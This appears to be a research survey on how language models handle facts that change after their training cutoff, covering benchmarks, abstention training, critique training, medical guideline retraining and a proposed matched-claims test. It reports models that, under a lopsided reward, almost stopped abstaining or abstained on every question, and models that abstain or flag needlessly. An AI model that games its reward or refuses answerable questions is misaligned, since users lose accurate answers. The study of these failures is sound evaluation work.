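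*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on new questions about the news every day for two weeks, and the best chatbots answered about 95% correctly. On RealTimeQA, an older benchmark of weekly news questions, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022.

The benchmark *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, partly by giving them misleading documents from the wrong period. GPT-4o had the best average score, 79.4%, but every model had trouble with those documents. *ChroKnowledge* (2024) separates questions about facts that change over time from questions about facts that don't. *EvoWiki* (2025) sorts facts into stable, changed and entirely new, and finds that models often give outdated answers about the changed ones.

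A second group of benchmarks tests reasoning about order and duration. *TimeBench* (2023) covers tasks from understanding written dates to relating events to one another, and *Test of Time* (2024) has separate sections for date arithmetic and for relations such as before and after. A model needs these skills to work out whether a scheduled event has already happened. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) found that training on one benchmark hardly improved scores on another. They trained six small models on parts of *Test of Time* and a similar benchmark called *TRAM*. Scores rose by 7 to 23 points on the part used for training, but changed by −3 to +1 points on the same kind of task in the other benchmark. Background knowledge also affected scores more than numerical or logical reasoning did.

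A third group tests whether a model can answer as of a set date without using knowledge of later events. *ExAnte* (2025) measured how often later knowledge leaks into the answer and found no prompt that reliably prevented this. In newer results on the same kind of task, GPT-5.4 revealed the date of a later event in 22% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.6 in 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42%. These models failed to ignore newer information, whereas a model that gives a stale answer lacks it.

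None of these benchmarks seems to reward a model for flagging a claim that may have changed. If only correct answers count, "As of June 2026, P versus NP was unsolved" scores no higher than "P versus NP is unsolved". MedChangeQA and TempoMed-Bench, which test changed medical conclusions, score only which answer a model chooses. ExAnte's date questions reward a model for declining to answer, but declining is always right on those questions.

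### Learning to abstain

The most obvious approach is to keep training a model on newer text. *Carpe Diem* (2023) tried this with successive versions of Wikipedia and found that models forgot facts that hadn't changed and still repeated some that were out of date. Researchers have since tried more specific kinds of training.

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reply "No Answer" when a document doesn't answer a question about a particular time. One question in their dataset, TimeQA, asks who was married to Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. Karina had divorced in 1965, so no name is correct, but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre.

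The models first learned from worked examples by a stronger model. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model correctly abstains,}\\ \text{overlap} + \text{exact match} & \text{if it answers an answerable question,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

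Overlap and exact match are each worth up to 1, so a perfect answer earns 2 and a correct abstention earns 1. This makes the result very sensitive to the share of unanswerable questions, $u$. Suppose a model can't tell which questions are unanswerable, and let $a$ be its chance of a perfect answer when one exists. Ignoring partial credit, answering earns $2a(1-u)$ on average and abstaining earns $u$, so answering pays when

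$$a > \frac{u}{2(1-u)}.$$

In the original data, 12.4% of the easier questions were unanswerable, so answering was a better choice than abstaining whenever the model had more than a 7% chance of being right. Zhou and colleagues report that the model largely ignored the option to abstain. When they raised the share of unanswerable questions to 50%, which also raised that threshold to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

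With the original data, reinforcement learning did improve the answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the answer key exactly on 43% of the easier questions and 36% of the harder ones, compared with 40% and 30% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better than both models.

The researchers also tested whether the habit of abstaining carried over to three general datasets that don't test knowledge of time. These are the study's closest thing to a test on stable facts. The table adds up the results for all three, which together have about 2,000 unanswerable questions.

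| Model | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 1,320 | 1,417 |
| 1.5B, after reinforcement learning | 24 | 6 |
| 7B, before training | 217 | 123 |
| 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 1,137 | 556 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the larger model abstain correctly about five times as often, but it also made the model abstain needlessly more than four times as often. Reinforcement learning made the smaller model almost stop abstaining, even when it should have abstained. The training seems to have changed how often the models abstained more than how well they chose when to abstain.

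### Learning to criticise the use of later knowledge

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that ExAnte measures. It argues that examples of good answers can't teach a model to answer as of a given date, because the same sentence may be acceptable for one date and not for another. For example, "Elon Musk acquired Twitter" is acceptable in an answer as of 2023 but not in one as of 2020.

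They therefore had GPT-5.4 read a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer, explain whether the answer used later knowledge, and give a verdict. Two Qwen2.5 models learned to write these critiques. In the test, the models answered without writing a critique first. In one task, they had to give the date of an event that took place 1, 14 or 30 days after the cutoff. In the other, they had to write factual claims about a topic in the style of Wikipedia.

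| Model and training | Later date revealed | Claims using later knowledge | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 76.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, example answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, none | 69.8% | 23.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, example answers | 20.8% | 16.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, critiques | 5.8% | 11.8% | 73.8% |

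The first column can't show whether the training also made the models express doubt about facts from before the cutoff. Every event in that task happened after the cutoff, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would score a perfect 0%. The researchers acknowledge this and use the accuracy of the Wikipedia-style claims as a check. That accuracy rose by more than four points for both models, which is some evidence that the training did not damage their recall of earlier facts. But the measure covers only the claims a model made, so a model could also improve by leaving out claims it was less likely to get right. Adding events from before the cutoff to the date questions would test for excessive doubt directly.

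The method might help with stale answers if the critiques instead identified which claims may be out of date and which are safe. A teacher model could write these critiques after reading a draft, the training cutoff and today's date. Identifying the safe claims would matter as much as identifying the outdated ones, because the model also has to learn when not to add a flag. There seems to be no published test of this.

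### Training on guideline contrasts

Huang and colleagues tried to replace a model's outdated medical knowledge instead of making it more cautious. They showed Qwen3 4B current recommendations from US cancer guidelines and asked whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they asked it to give an alternative and explain the clinical difference. Each training item contrasted the current recommendation with the model's alternatives, some of which may never have appeared in any guideline.

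The researchers turned the same contrasts into four kinds of exam question. Questions in which the model had to match several related patients to one shared list of answers worked best, and the table shows the results for these.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer staging, rules revised often | 54.5% | 62.4% |
| Cancer staging, rules revised less often | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| Liver cancer guideline, 92.2% of the answer key still current | 63.1% | 82.1% |
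| Lung cancer guideline, 43.8% of the answer key still current | 32.7% | 23.2% |

Of the three studies, this one has the most encouraging results on stable facts. The model improved on the staging rules that changed less often and on the liver cancer questions, most of which still had the same answers. Its score on a general test based on clinicians' chats also rose slightly, from 0.247 to 0.263. AlphaEdit, a method that edits a model's weights directly, lowered that score to 0.087 and the liver cancer score to 55.7%.

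However, these tests measure only whether the model answers correctly, so they wouldn't show whether it had started to hedge. The training also doesn't teach the model anything about the passage of time. Once the guidelines change again, the model will give the newly learned recommendations with no more warning than it gave the old ones.

### A test with matched claims

A better test would start with pairs of claims, one that changed after the model's cutoff and one that didn't. The two claims in each pair should be of the same kind and about equally well known. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP would make a good pair. Another pair could be a paper that a journal has retracted since the cutoff and a sound one from the same journal and year. The number of web pages about each subject before the cutoff would be a reasonable measure of how well known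 it was.

Matching changed and stable facts for fame matters because changed facts are often about better-known subjects. In EvoWiki, the subjects of changed facts are on average 2.6 times as popular as those of stable facts. If a model did better on one category, the fame of its subjects could be part of the reason.

If the pairs are well matched, a model without search shouldn't be able to tell which claim has changed. If it flags the changed claims much more often, the first things to check are whether its training data runs past the stated cutoff and whether the wording reveals which claim changed. The test also needs stable claims, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings. Without search, a good model should flag both claims in a pair at similar rates and almost none of the stable claims. With search, it should correct the changed claim and state the unchanged one plainly.

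The tester can then vary three conditions:

- **Gap:** the prompt gives a date 1, 6, 13 or 24 months after the cutoff.
- **Date:** the prompt either includes the date or leaves it out.
- **Search:** the model either can or can't search the web.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to ask about the same 900 historical events under ten cutoff dates. Varying the date lets a claim serve as its own control. If an official left office ten months after the cutoff, the claim that they hold that office is still true six months after the cutoff but false at 13 months.

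Tests with live search have to use the real date, because the search would return pages from after an invented one. A 24-month gap requires a model whose cutoff is at least two years old, because nobody knows the answers for dates that haven't arrived. Each claim needs four answers with a date and one without when the model has no search, and one with a date and one without when it does. That makes seven answers per claim, or 4,200 for 600 claims (200 pairs and 200 stable claims).

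Before scoring, the tester should ask the model what was true at its cutoff and remove any claim it gets wrong. Otherwise the test will count fabricated answers as stale ones. The two main scores are then

$$\text{stale rate} = \frac{\text{changed claims stated as current with no flag}}{\text{all changed claims}},$$

$$\text{needless-flag rate} = \frac{\text{unchanged claims with a flag}}{\text{all unchanged claims}}.$$

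Evaluators should report the needless-flag rate separately for the unchanged members of the pairs and for the stable claims, because a flag is reasonable on P versus NP but not on the Battle of Hastings. An answer dated with a phrase such as "As of June 2026" should count as flagged, and a general disclaimer should count as a flag on every claim in the answer. Refusals should be counted separately.

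For calibration, the tester can ask the model how likely each claim is to still hold, then compare its percentages with the results.

### Why one accuracy score misleads

Suppose one model never flags anything and another flags every answer. Both take the test without search and correctly recall every answer as of their cutoff. The table adds a third model that flags 80% of the claims in the pairs and 5% of the stable claims. All the numbers are invented.

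| Score | Never flags | Always flags | Flags selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ignoring flags | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy, if a flagged stale answer counts as right | 67% | 100% | 93% |
| Accuracy, if every flagged answer counts as no answer | 67% | 0% | 38% |
| Stale rate | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Needless flags, unchanged claims in pairs | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Needless flags, stable claims | 0% | 100% | 5% |

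Ordinary accuracy is the same for all three models, because 400 of the 600 claims still hold and flags don't affect the score. The model that always flags looks perfect if flags earn credit and useless if they count as refusals. The selective model doesn't come first under any of these rules, though only its flags help a reader tell which claims may have changed.

The last three rows show how the models differ and can be used to estimate how each would do in ordinary use. Suppose 150 of 1,000 everyday questions have answers that can change, and 30 of those have changed. The selective model would flag about 163 answers, 15% of them stale. The model that always flags would flag all 1,000, 3% of them stale.

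Calibration alone can also mislead. On the same everyday questions, where 97% of claims still hold, a model that gives every claim a 97% chance of still holding would have a calibration error of zero, even though it is as confident about last month's share price as about the Battle of Hastings. The tester also has to weight the results to match everyday questions. A third of the claims in the test have changed, so without weighting, the same model would seem overconfident by 30 points.

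### Clues, shortcuts and outdated answer keys

A question can reveal whether its answer has changed. The year is the most obvious clue, and Elbadry and colleagues had to control for it when they tested their probes. Here, both claims in a pair should have the same date in the prompt and no year in the question. "Is she still the governor?" also suggests a change, so a tester who uses "still" should use it for both claims. It also helps to run a simple program that gets only the date and the kind of claim. If the program separates changed from unchanged claims as well as the model does, the model's score is weak evidence of its knowledge.

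Some answers are right only because the facts haven't changed, as with the repeated figures that FinDendro excluded. In the everyday example, a program that repeated every answer from its cutoff would be right 97% of the time, so accuracy on such a mix of changed and unchanged facts can't show whether a model keeps up with changes. Asai and colleagues' test has a similar weakness, because the model has to judge whether an event has ever occurred, and the right answer is "no" at all ten cutoff dates. Their best prompt raised the success rate from 72% to 90%, but a prompt that just made the model answer "no" more often would also have raised it.

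When a model can search, picking the newest page is another shortcut. Hu and colleagues found that in two existing benchmarks, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one. They built a harder test and gave GPT-5.4 mini different sets of documents:

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and similar pages on a different question | 55.6% |
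| With republished old claims and invented ones as well, sources hidden | 34.0% |

A test that lets the model search should include some newer pages that don't answer the question. Saving the pages would let other testers reproduce the result.

Answer keys, like models, go out of date as the world changes. Hu and colleagues checked answers that the original benchmarks had marked wrong and found that changes in the world had caused 86% of the errors in the keys. Usually the correct answer had changed, and sometimes the cited page no longer supported the answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that a considerable share of the questions in five widely used factuality benchmarks are outdated.

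An outdated answer key can reverse a result by counting stale answers as correct and current ones as wrong. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the lung cancer score fell in all four training formats, probably because the models had learned newer recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same questions, though only 43.8% of the key was still current. If both figures are right, it gave the outdated answer to at least 41% of the questions, and its high score is evidence of a serious problem.

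The FreshLLMs project promises to update FreshQA's answers weekly or on request. For the matched test, each answer should have the date it became true, the date it stopped being true if it has, and the date somebody last checked it. Legal texts make this easier than most sources. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) uses customs law, where an amendment names the text it replaces and the date it takes effect. For other subjects, the tester should recheck both claims in every pair on the day of the test, because the unchanged claim could change at any time. The tester also needs to rebuild the pairs for each new model, since one with a later cutoff may have already learned about the change.
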